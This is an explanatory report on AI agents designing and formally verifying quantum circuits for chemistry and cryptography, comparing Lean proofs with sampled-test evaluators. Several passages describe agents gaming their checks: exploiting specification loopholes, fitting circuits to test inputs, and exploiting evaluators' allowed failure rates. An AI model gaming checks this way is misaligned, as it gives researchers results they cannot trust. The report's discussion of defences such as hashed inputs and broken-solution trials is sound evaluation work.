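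This protection requires few extra resources. Extending the published estimate from the lowest state to the whole window increases it by 0.85%. The window is also wide enough to be useful in chemistry, because the sextet lies about 75 millihartree above the quartet. But the doublet and quartet differ by only about 0.1 millihartree, so a calculation with an error of 1 millihartree can't determine their order. Reducing the error to 0.1 millihartree would take about ten times as many walk steps and might still not be enough.

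### What Lean proved and what it took as given

The proof covers:

- **The circuit itself**, gate by gate, including the preparation of any special states it uses.
- **The errors inside the circuit.** Besides the error of phase estimation, these include small errors in the rotations that prepare the weights, which change the Hamiltonian by at most 4 × 10⁻⁷ hartree.
- **An upper bound on E₀.** The number of walk steps depends on how far the window extends above E_min, so the proof has to rule out a higher E₀. No state has an average energy below E₀, so the average energy of any trial state is an upper bound. The agents built a trial state from 3,000 arrangements of the electrons, and Lean checked that its energy gives a bound of −130.1526 hartree. This is 0.31 hartree lower than the bound in the baseline and shortens the walk by about 3%.

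The proof takes the Hamiltonian as given. A full description of the repulsion between electrons in 58 orbitals has up to 58⁴ entries, or about 11 million. The specification instead uses the numbers that Low and colleagues published in 2025 for a compressed, "factorised" version. On a standard classical test, the compression changes the energy by 0.28 millihartree. Added to the circuit's 1 millihartree, this gives 1.28 millihartree, which is within chemical accuracy. The 0.28 is an estimate, not a guaranteed limit, because the test uses a high-spin state, where the classical method works well, and Low and colleagues found that errors in such tests can differ substantially from those in calculations on low-spin states.

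Fixing the factorisation also prevented the agents from looking for better ways to represent the Hamiltonian, one of the field's most productive methods. Between 2017 and 2025, researchers reduced the number of Toffoli gates for a standard model of FeMoco, the iron-molybdenum cluster in a nitrogen-fixing enzyme, by a factor of about 150,000, and many of those gains came from better representations. Shirobokov and colleagues excluded such changes to keep circuit design separate from the classical work of fitting a Hamiltonian, and they list this exclusion among the limits of their specifications.

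The specification also assumes that the circuit starts in a state of definite energy, but in practice people can prepare only an approximation. If the squared overlap between that approximation and the lowest-energy state is ½, phase estimation finds E₀ in half of the runs, so the calculation takes two runs on average, and each run has to prepare the state again. Earlier estimates also leave out state preparation, though it may require many gates. For a larger model of FeMoco, Low and colleagues estimate that preparation takes 0.76 to 1.3 billion Toffoli gates, about as many as phase estimation. If the same holds for the enzyme, reducing the number of gates in phase estimation would leave preparation as the larger part of the total.

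### A qubit for every choice

Most terms of the Hamiltonian are complicated in the original orbitals, but after a change of coordinates each acts on a single orbital. The walk step makes this change with 57 rotations, whose angles depend on the chosen term, then applies the term and rotates back.

The baseline stores the index of the chosen term in binary and looks up the angles in a table, 19 at a time. Each angle has 13 bits, so 19 angles fill a register of 247 qubits. A lookup from a binary index takes ANDs, and therefore T gates, as with the coefficients in the arcsin circuit.

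The agents' circuit uses a "one-hot" register, in which every choice has its own qubit and only the chosen one's qubit is set to 1. Suppose there are eight choices, and one bit of an angle has to be 1 for choices 3 and 5 only. With binary digits a, b and c, these choices are 011 and 101, so the bit is (a ⊕ b)c, which takes an AND. With a one-hot register it is q₃ ⊕ q₅, which takes two controlled-NOT gates and no T gates. Building the register takes ANDs, but it then supplies all 741 bits of the 57 angles without a table.

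The disadvantage of a one-hot register is the number of qubits it needs. A 2025 paper by Caesura and colleagues had found it narrowly worse than the table for this reason and suggested mixing it with binary. The agents did that. Their circuit chooses between 290 sets of angles, but the register has only 145 qubits because each stands for two sets. One more qubit, s, records which of the two the circuit needs.

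Let M₀ and M₁ be the values of an angle bit in the first and second set of the chosen pair, and let q be the qubit that switches the rotation on. The circuit computes

(q ⊕ qs ⊕ M₁)(qs ⊕ M₀) ⊕ M₀₁,

where M₀₁ is 1 if both M₀ and M₁ are 1. Controlled-NOT gates can read all three M values from the one-hot register. If q is 1 and s is 0, the formula becomes (1 ⊕ M₁)M₀ ⊕ M₀₁, which is M₀ because M₀M₁ = M₀₁. If q and s are both 1, it gives M₁, and if q is 0, it gives 0. This takes one AND per angle bit, which the baseline already used to switch its rotations on and off, and one more per rotation for qs.

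The agents used the same idea when preparing the weights of the terms, where it reduced each table lookup from 1,968 T gates to 390. These two changes account for 96% of the T gates saved per walk step:

| Part of a walk step | T gates, baseline | T gates, agents' circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations and their angles | 37,688 | 23,636 |
| Decoding the index | 264 | 440 |
| Swapping spins | 928 | 464 |
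| Preparing the weights, outer stage | 1,032 | 598 |
| Preparing the weights, inner stage | 5,888 | 2,264 |
| Total | 45,800 | 27,402 |

A smaller saving comes from the electrons' spins. The rotations act only on the spin-up qubits, so the baseline swaps the spin-down qubits into their place when needed, using 58 controlled swaps each time. But the only effect of swapping two qubits is to reverse the sign of one state, (|01⟩ − |10⟩)/√2. The agents' circuit therefore checks whether an odd number of the 58 orbitals are in that state and, if so, reverses the sign once. This check uses as many T gates as one round of swaps, but its result can be used for two rounds.

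The finished circuit has 333 logical qubits instead of 481, mainly because it no longer needs the 247-qubit angle register. It uses 1.31 billion T gates instead of 2.26 billion. The spacetime cost falls by a factor of 2.49, from 1.09 × 10¹² to 4.37 × 10¹¹.

### How the baseline came down first

The published design from 2025 has 1,150 qubits and takes 51,510 walk steps of 9,535 Toffoli gates each, for a spacetime cost of 2.26 × 10¹². Before comparing it with the agents' circuit, Shirobokov and colleagues roughly halved this figure:

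- They found that the published number of steps depended on two energies from slightly different Hamiltonians, which made the distance between them about 0.6 hartree too large. With this corrected and a better bound on E₀, the walk has about 49,100 steps, even with the 0.1-hartree window included.
- They shortened each angle from 15 bits to 13, which loses nothing because the overall sign of a set of coordinates does not matter. This saves 114 qubits. They also added 16 qubits for the phase-estimation register, which brought the total to 1,052.
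- They applied newer techniques from Low, Huggins and colleagues (2026), in *A Denser Planar Surface Code*, such as loading the angles in three batches and using idle qubits as workspace. The number of qubits fell to 481, while the number of Toffoli gates per step rose to 11,517.

Most of the reduction comes from the last change, which uses more gates but far fewer qubits. The correction in the first item also made the comparison stricter. A similar check of the molecule's baseline would probably have caught the missed unit conversion.

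### A problem that ordinary computers have already solved

The energies of the 58-orbital model can now be calculated without a quantum computer. Menczer, van Damme and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel implementation of the Density Matrix Renormalization Group method*, calculated its lowest doublet, quartet and sextet energies on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Their method compresses the quantum state into a chain of smaller tables and improves them one at a time. They estimate the largest error from this compression at around 0.01 millihartree, so an agent looking for an energy to write into an empty circuit could have found an accurate one in their paper.

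The calculation did not settle which spin state of the real enzyme has the lowest energy. The orbitals left out of the model affect the energies by more than the 0.1 millihartree gap between the doublet and quartet, so Menczer and colleagues called for larger models. Shirobokov and colleagues use the 58-orbital version because earlier resource estimates did, and they expect the circuit improvements to carry over to larger models. Menczer and colleagues also expected calculations with well over 100 electrons in 100 orbitals to become possible soon on ordinary computers.

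### Which circuit is closest to real hardware?

Shirobokov and colleagues compare the three scientific circuits with two classes of future machine. The ranges below show where different estimates put the largest circuit that each class could run:

| | Logical qubits | T gates |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-term machines | 500 to 2,000 | 0.3 to 3 billion |
| Enzyme circuit | 333 | 1.3 billion |
| Application-scale machines | 5,000 to 20,000 | 30 to 300 billion |
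| Fusion circuit, one average run | 4,338 | 106 billion |
| Molecule circuit | 6,033 | 100 billion |

The enzyme circuit is the closest of the three to fitting on a projected machine. It has fewer qubits than the lowest estimate for a medium-term machine, and its number of T gates is within the estimated range. But it is still far too long for the first error-corrected machines. Researchers project that those machines will run a million operations, and the enzyme circuit needs about 1,300 times that number. The other two circuits need about 100,000 times that number, and the fusion calculation also needs 500 runs.

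The enzyme baseline, with 481 qubits and 2.26 billion T gates, was already in the medium-term range, and the agents' circuit is more comfortably within it. The change matters more for the other two problems, because the agents' circuits do not exceed the highest estimate for application-scale machines, while both baselines do. The fusion baseline has 959 billion T gates and the molecule baseline has 804 billion, or about 380 billion with the correct box width.

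A model large enough to settle the enzyme's spin states would be harder to run. Low and colleagues (2026) say that the number of Toffoli gates in such calculations grows roughly with the square of the number of orbitals. If the agents' circuit grows in the same way, it would need about 5 billion T gates for twice as many orbitals, which is beyond the medium-term range.

The same paper estimates that the smaller FeMoco model, which has 108 places for electrons to the enzyme's 116, would need 89,000 physical qubits and just under a month of running time, or 1.1 million qubits and about an hour. These figures assume one error in every thousand physical operations. Low and colleagues worked out most of the layout by hand and do not expect the numbers to be exact. Even the smaller machine would have about 850 times as many physical qubits as Google's Willow chip.

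## Other ways of checking quantum circuits made by AI in 2026

In October 2026 alone, the month before Google's announcement, five papers described AI agents that designed quantum circuits or wrote proofs about them. Three covered problems whose solutions an ordinary computer can check directly. The other two used Lean, but for algorithms that were already known.

### Tests that allow some failures

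Gu and colleagues, who work mainly at Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, asked the language model Claude Mythos 5 to design eight circuits. The model wrote Python programs that generate circuits. A separate program, the evaluator, checked each circuit and returned its errors and score, and the model tried again. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates, which is close to Google's spacetime cost. Gu and colleagues described the tasks to the model in plain language and left the checking to the evaluator, whereas Google's researchers wrote their specifications in Lean.

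In seven of the eight tasks, the new circuits use fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best earlier ones. The eighth task is modular inversion. For example, the inverse of 3 modulo 7 is 5, because 3 × 5 is 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Shor's algorithm needs such inverses to add points on an elliptic curve, which it does many times when attacking elliptic-curve cryptography.

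Ordinary computers can calculate inverses with divsteps, a method that uses a long series of simple steps, each chosen according to the current numbers. A quantum circuit has to be reversible, so it cannot simply erase its earlier choices, and storing them all takes many qubits. In a 53-hour search, Claude found formulas that recover some of these choices from numbers the circuit still holds. One resulting circuit has 12% more qubits than the most compact earlier design but 17 times fewer gates, according to Antipov's (2026) report on the Russian news site SecurityLab, *53 часа на задачу, над которой ученые бились годами*.

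A Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？*, describes the public test program for this task. For each of 100,000 sampled inputs, the program follows one string of 0s and 1s and its sign through the circuit, much as a kickmix simulator does. It then checks the coordinates of the resulting point, the phase and whether the workspace qubits have returned to 0. A circuit passes if no more than 20 of the 100,000 runs fail. A circuit with twice that failure rate, which would fail 40 times on average, would pass less than once in 2,000 attempts.

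Claude's design uses this allowance by running 533 rounds of divsteps, which gives wrong results for a few rare inputs that need more. A Lean proof published with the code shows that 590 rounds are always enough, so a circuit without these failures would need up to 11% more rounds. The proof also covers the mathematics of recovering earlier choices, but not the complete circuit or its gate count, for which Gu and colleagues relied on the evaluator.

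Another task was to decode Reed–Solomon codes, a kind of error-correcting code, as part of a quantum algorithm for optimisation. Claude ran 403 million simulations and found that the circuit almost never has to store more than one exceptional intermediate value. Claude therefore reserved 19 qubits for that value, instead of the hundreds needed in the worst case. Antipov reports that about one run in 10,000 needs more space and fails, which the task permits.

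Google's arcsin specification would have ruled out both shortcuts, although Shor's algorithm can tolerate a few wrong results.

### How much a few failures can change the result

The evaluator tests one string at a time, but the finished circuit has to work on superpositions. Khattar and colleagues, from Google Quantum AI, calculated how far the output can be off in that case. Suppose a circuit fails on a share ε of its inputs, with each input weighted by its squared amplitude. The failing branches then have a combined length of √ε. The circuit turns them into other states of the same length, so the output can differ from the correct one by at most √ε + √ε = 2√ε. (This assumes that the circuit never sends two different inputs to the same output.)

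Google's fusion and molecule specifications limit the same kind of distance to 0.01. A failure rate of 20 in 100,000 gives 2√0.0002, or about 0.028, so after a single use of the circuit, the probability of any later measurement result could be wrong by up to 2.8 percentage points. Errors can add up when an algorithm uses the circuit repeatedly.

Because of the square root, a ten times smaller distance takes a hundred times as many tests. Khattar and colleagues want the chance that a bad circuit slips through to be at most 2⁻¹²⁸. At that level of confidence, N tests without a failure show that ε is at most about 88.7/N:

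| Tests passed without a failure | Highest possible failure rate | Highest possible distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 0.87% | 0.19 |
| 102,400 | 0.087% | 0.059 |
| 3.5 million | 0.0025% | 0.01 |

A fast simulator can easily run a few million tests. Khattar and colleagues ran 102,400 tests of a Reed–Solomon decoder in 150 seconds, and their software can handle circuits with more than 100 million gates.

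Random testing is impractical for a block that a circuit repeats very often. The fusion circuit has 747,000 walk steps, so guaranteeing a total distance of at most 0.01 by adding up their errors would require each step to be accurate to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. Showing this would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ random tests, even if the walk step were a kickmix circuit. A proof that covers every input avoids the problem, and so does testing every input when there are few enough, as Khattar and colleagues do for their inverse square root.

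The test inputs must also resemble the ones the algorithm will use. If a tester draws numbers evenly between 0 and 1 but the algorithm's superposition is concentrated near 1, a circuit that fails only near 1 will look much better in the tests than it is. Khattar and colleagues therefore specify how to draw the inputs for each task.

AI agents can make testing less reliable by fitting a circuit to its tests. Earlier in 2026, a public competition called ecdsa.fail invited people to improve circuits for adding points on an elliptic curve. The score was the peak number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates executed per run, according to *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), a paper about the competition. More than 100 people took part, most with no background in quantum computing, and their AI coding agents cut the number of Toffoli gates roughly in half. But *Automating quantum circuit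 optimization with AI agents* (Crichigno and Flammia, 2026) points out that some of the competition's approximate circuits suited only the inputs used to test them.

Khattar and colleagues guard against this by generating the test inputs from a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of the submitted circuit. Changing a single gate changes all the inputs, so nobody can store the right answers in the circuit. In a competition, their verifier also mixes in a secret number. Otherwise, an agent could keep adding useless gates until its circuit happened to get easy inputs.

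The verifier was built for a Kaggle contest with $150,000 in prizes. One of the contest's three tasks covers the kind of table lookups and rotations that the enzyme circuit uses. Tests check the kickmix parts, and formulas give the resources needed for other parts, such as preparing certain states. In Google's enzyme problem, by contrast, the Lean proof covers those parts too. Google Quantum AI published the contest paper less than three weeks before the Lean paper, so it evidently still considers tests useful for problems that allow them.

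### Exact checks without a simulation

Crichigno and Flammia, of the quantum software company Phasecraft (Flammia is also at Virginia Tech), had agents based on Claude models compete to solve three problems. They chose problems for which an ordinary computer can decide exactly whether a solution is valid, and used no sampled tests.

A fermion-to-qubit encoding represents electrons on qubits so that exchanging two electrons reverses the sign of their quantum state. It uses strings of one-qubit operations, two strings for each place an electron can occupy. An encoding is valid exactly when every two of its strings anticommute, meaning that applying them in the opposite order reverses the sign of the result.

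It is easy to check whether two strings anticommute. The gates X and Z anticommute if they act on the same qubit, and gates on different qubits commute. Two strings therefore anticommute if their gates anticommute on an odd number of qubits. For example, "X on qubit 1" anticommutes with "Z on qubits 1 and 2", but "X on qubits 1 and 2" does not, because the two sign changes cancel. The largest encoding in the study has 225 places and 450 strings, which makes 101,025 pairs. A computer can check them all, although it could never store the amplitudes of 225 qubits.

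The agents tried to lower the total number of one-qubit operations in the encoded Hamiltonian. For the 225-site lattice, they reached 10,749, which is 37% below the 17,025 of the standard Jordan–Wigner encoding but only about 11% below the 12,020 of another standard encoding.

In the second problem, the agents had to arrange a simulation on a grid of 64 qubits where gates can act only on neighbours. They used 73% fewer swaps than the published reference. This comparison also favours the agents, because Crichigno and Flammia found before the competition that a simple rule beats the reference in every case they tried. The verifier replays the schedule and checks that every gate acts on qubits that are adjacent at that moment.

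The third problem was to build circuits from controlled-NOT gates and rotations. The verifier tries every string of 0s and 1s (256 for eight qubits) and checks the phase and the final string. The agents used up to 66% fewer controlled-NOT gates than a standard method, and their circuits are the best possible for up to four qubits.

None of the three scores counts T gates. Controlled-NOT gates and swaps are Clifford operations, which Google does not count, so the percentages are of little use for comparing the two projects' agents. The exact checks also depend on the special structure of each problem, and they could not show that a whole fusion simulation is accurate to 0.01.

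### Who checks the checker?

An exact check is useful only if the program that performs it is correct, and here an AI agent wrote that program as well. Before any agent could compete, Crichigno and Flammia therefore required each verifier to give the right result on a case with a known answer, reject deliberately broken solutions and, where possible, reproduce published results. A researcher approved the problem description at the start and the verifier at the end. After that, any change to the verifier would invalidate every score.

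The trials found serious mistakes. The first verifier for the circuit-building problem compared the phases but not the final strings, so a circuit could have skipped its last part, which restores the qubits, and still passed while using half the resources. A deliberately broken solution exposed this flaw before any agent could exploit it.

In the electron problem, the program left out parts of the Hamiltonian, an error discovered when it failed to reproduce a published table. After the fix, one set of numbers still did not match. For a lattice of nine sites, the table listed 237 as the lowest total for a Jordan–Wigner encoding. Crichigno and Flammia tried all 362,880 orderings of the sites and found that the lowest total is 201, so the table's value was wrong.

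Google's researchers discovered some gaps in their specifications, such as the Toffoli loophole, only after agents had exploited them. Trying broken solutions could help test Lean specifications too, but it would take more work. A test program rejects a bad circuit as soon as it runs. In Lean, an agent's failure to find a proof for a bad circuit does not mean that none exists. Someone would have to prove that the circuit violates the specification, as the short argument about empty circuits does for the enzyme.

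### Should the search itself be limited to correct circuits?

All the projects so far let agents propose any circuit and then rejected those that failed the checks. In February 2026, Song and colleagues argued that verification should instead constrain what an AI can generate. They reported verifying 200,000 adders in Lean.

This approach avoids wasting effort on circuits that don't work. Most of the changes Google's agents tried in the early arcsin search failed. If the generator can make only correct circuits, the search can concentrate on reducing the resources they use.

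The drawback is that somebody has to decide in advance which constructions are allowed, as with the rewriting rules of conventional circuit optimisers. The final arcsin circuit uses a block that the kickmix rules excluded, and the fusion circuit gives wrong energies for states that real electrons can't be in. A generator limited to exact versions of the old building blocks would have found neither circuit. The approach suits adders better, because everyone agrees on what an adder should do and the possible designs have a lot in common.

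The two approaches can also work together. The best encodings in Crichigno and Flammia's competition came from a move that always keeps a valid encoding valid. It takes any string P of one-qubit operations and multiplies P into every string of the encoding that anticommutes with it. This has the same effect as applying one reversible operation to all the strings at once, so it doesn't change which strings anticommute with each other. An agent can make thousands of such moves without checking the result each time. The rules did not require this move, and the verifier would have accepted a valid encoding from any other method.

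### Lean proofs for known algorithms

The two Lean projects from October 2026 did not search for cheaper circuits. Their agents wrote proofs about algorithms that people had already designed.

Ren and colleagues had agents build QEDIA, a Lean library for a quantum Hoare logic, under human supervision. As far as they know, it is the first quantum Hoare logic that language-model agents have formalized in a proof assistant. Some agents write proofs and others review them, and the review also covers whether a formal statement expresses the intended mathematics. The agents verified eleven programs, including the quantum Fourier transform, phase estimation and several building blocks for simulating electrons on a lattice.

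One of the eleven programs simulates a chain of magnetic spins, and its proof shows how a Hoare triple can express an approximation. The Hamiltonian has two parts, and the program alternates between them in N short steps. This only approximates applying both at once, because the order matters. The theorem holds for any permitted error ε of at least cθ²/(2N), where θ is the simulated time and c measures how much the order matters.

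The precondition tests for the input state |ψ⟩, with its value scaled down to 1/(1 + ε). If F is the probability that the output passes a test for the ideal final state, the postcondition has the value (F + ε)/(1 + ε). The triple means that the postcondition's value is at least as large as the precondition's, so F + ε ≥ 1, or F ≥ 1 − ε. With c = 2 and θ = 1, for example, 1,000 steps guarantee a probability of at least 99.9%. The proof covers chains of any length and any number of steps, which no set of tests could do.

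QEDIA has no theorems about gate counts, so an agent could use it to prove that a new circuit works but not that the circuit uses fewer gates.

*Lean-QuantumAlg* also covers resources, in some respects more fully than Google's library does. A person first defines the problem, the operations a machine may use, and the resources each operation uses. Agents then supply the algorithm and prove that it solves the problem within stated limits. These limits apply to a complete execution, including repeated runs and any ordinary computation afterwards. Shor's algorithm, for instance, needs an ordinary calculation to turn its measurement results into the factors of a number. Earlier tools that proved both correctness and gate counts left out such calculations. Google's search score also excludes ordinary computation, though its fusion cost includes all 500 runs.

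*Lean-QuantumAlg* also has a strict rule for borrowed qubits, which an algorithm may use as workspace even though they already hold someone else's data. The algorithm must return each borrowed qubit with its correlations with everything outside the algorithm unchanged. For example, suppose a borrowed qubit belongs to an entangled pair whose two measurement results always agree. If the algorithm returned a fresh qubit that gives 0 or 1 at random, measuring that qubit alone would not reveal the exchange, but its results would no longer always match its partner's.

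The agents verified nine algorithms in this framework, from textbook examples to quantum attacks on two widely used forms of encryption, RSA-2048 and P-256. The P-256 proof draws on 309,481 lines of code. A reviewer who already trusts the framework has to read about 280 of them, or 0.09%. For the other eight algorithms, the share is between 0.13% and 0.72%.

All five papers came out before Google's Lean paper, so they contain no outside judgement of its proofs or savings.

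The table compares the projects by the largest case each one covers:

| Project | Method | Largest case | Guarantee | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Tests on sampled inputs | Elliptic-curve point addition with 935 qubits and 4 million Toffoli gates | At most 20 failures in 100,000 tests | Describe the task and occasionally ask for a wider search |
| Khattar and colleagues | Tests on sampled inputs, or on all inputs where possible | A decoder with 86 million gates | A limit on the failure rate, with a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of error | Choose the tasks, the test inputs and the cost formulas |
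| Crichigno and Flammia | Exact checks for three special problems | An encoding on 225 qubits | Each solution is valid at the sizes checked | Approve the problem description and the verifier |
| Ren and colleagues | Lean proofs of known programs | Programs for any number of qubits | Correct behaviour, without gate counts | Supervise the agents |
| *Lean-QuantumAlg* | Lean proofs of known algorithms | Attacks on RSA-2048 and P-256 | Correct results within stated resource limits | Review the framework once, then under 1% of the code for each algorithm |
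| Shirobokov and colleagues | Lean proofs of new circuits | A molecule simulation with 6,033 qubits and 100 billion T gates | Correct behaviour at a stated cost | Write the specifications and work out the baselines |
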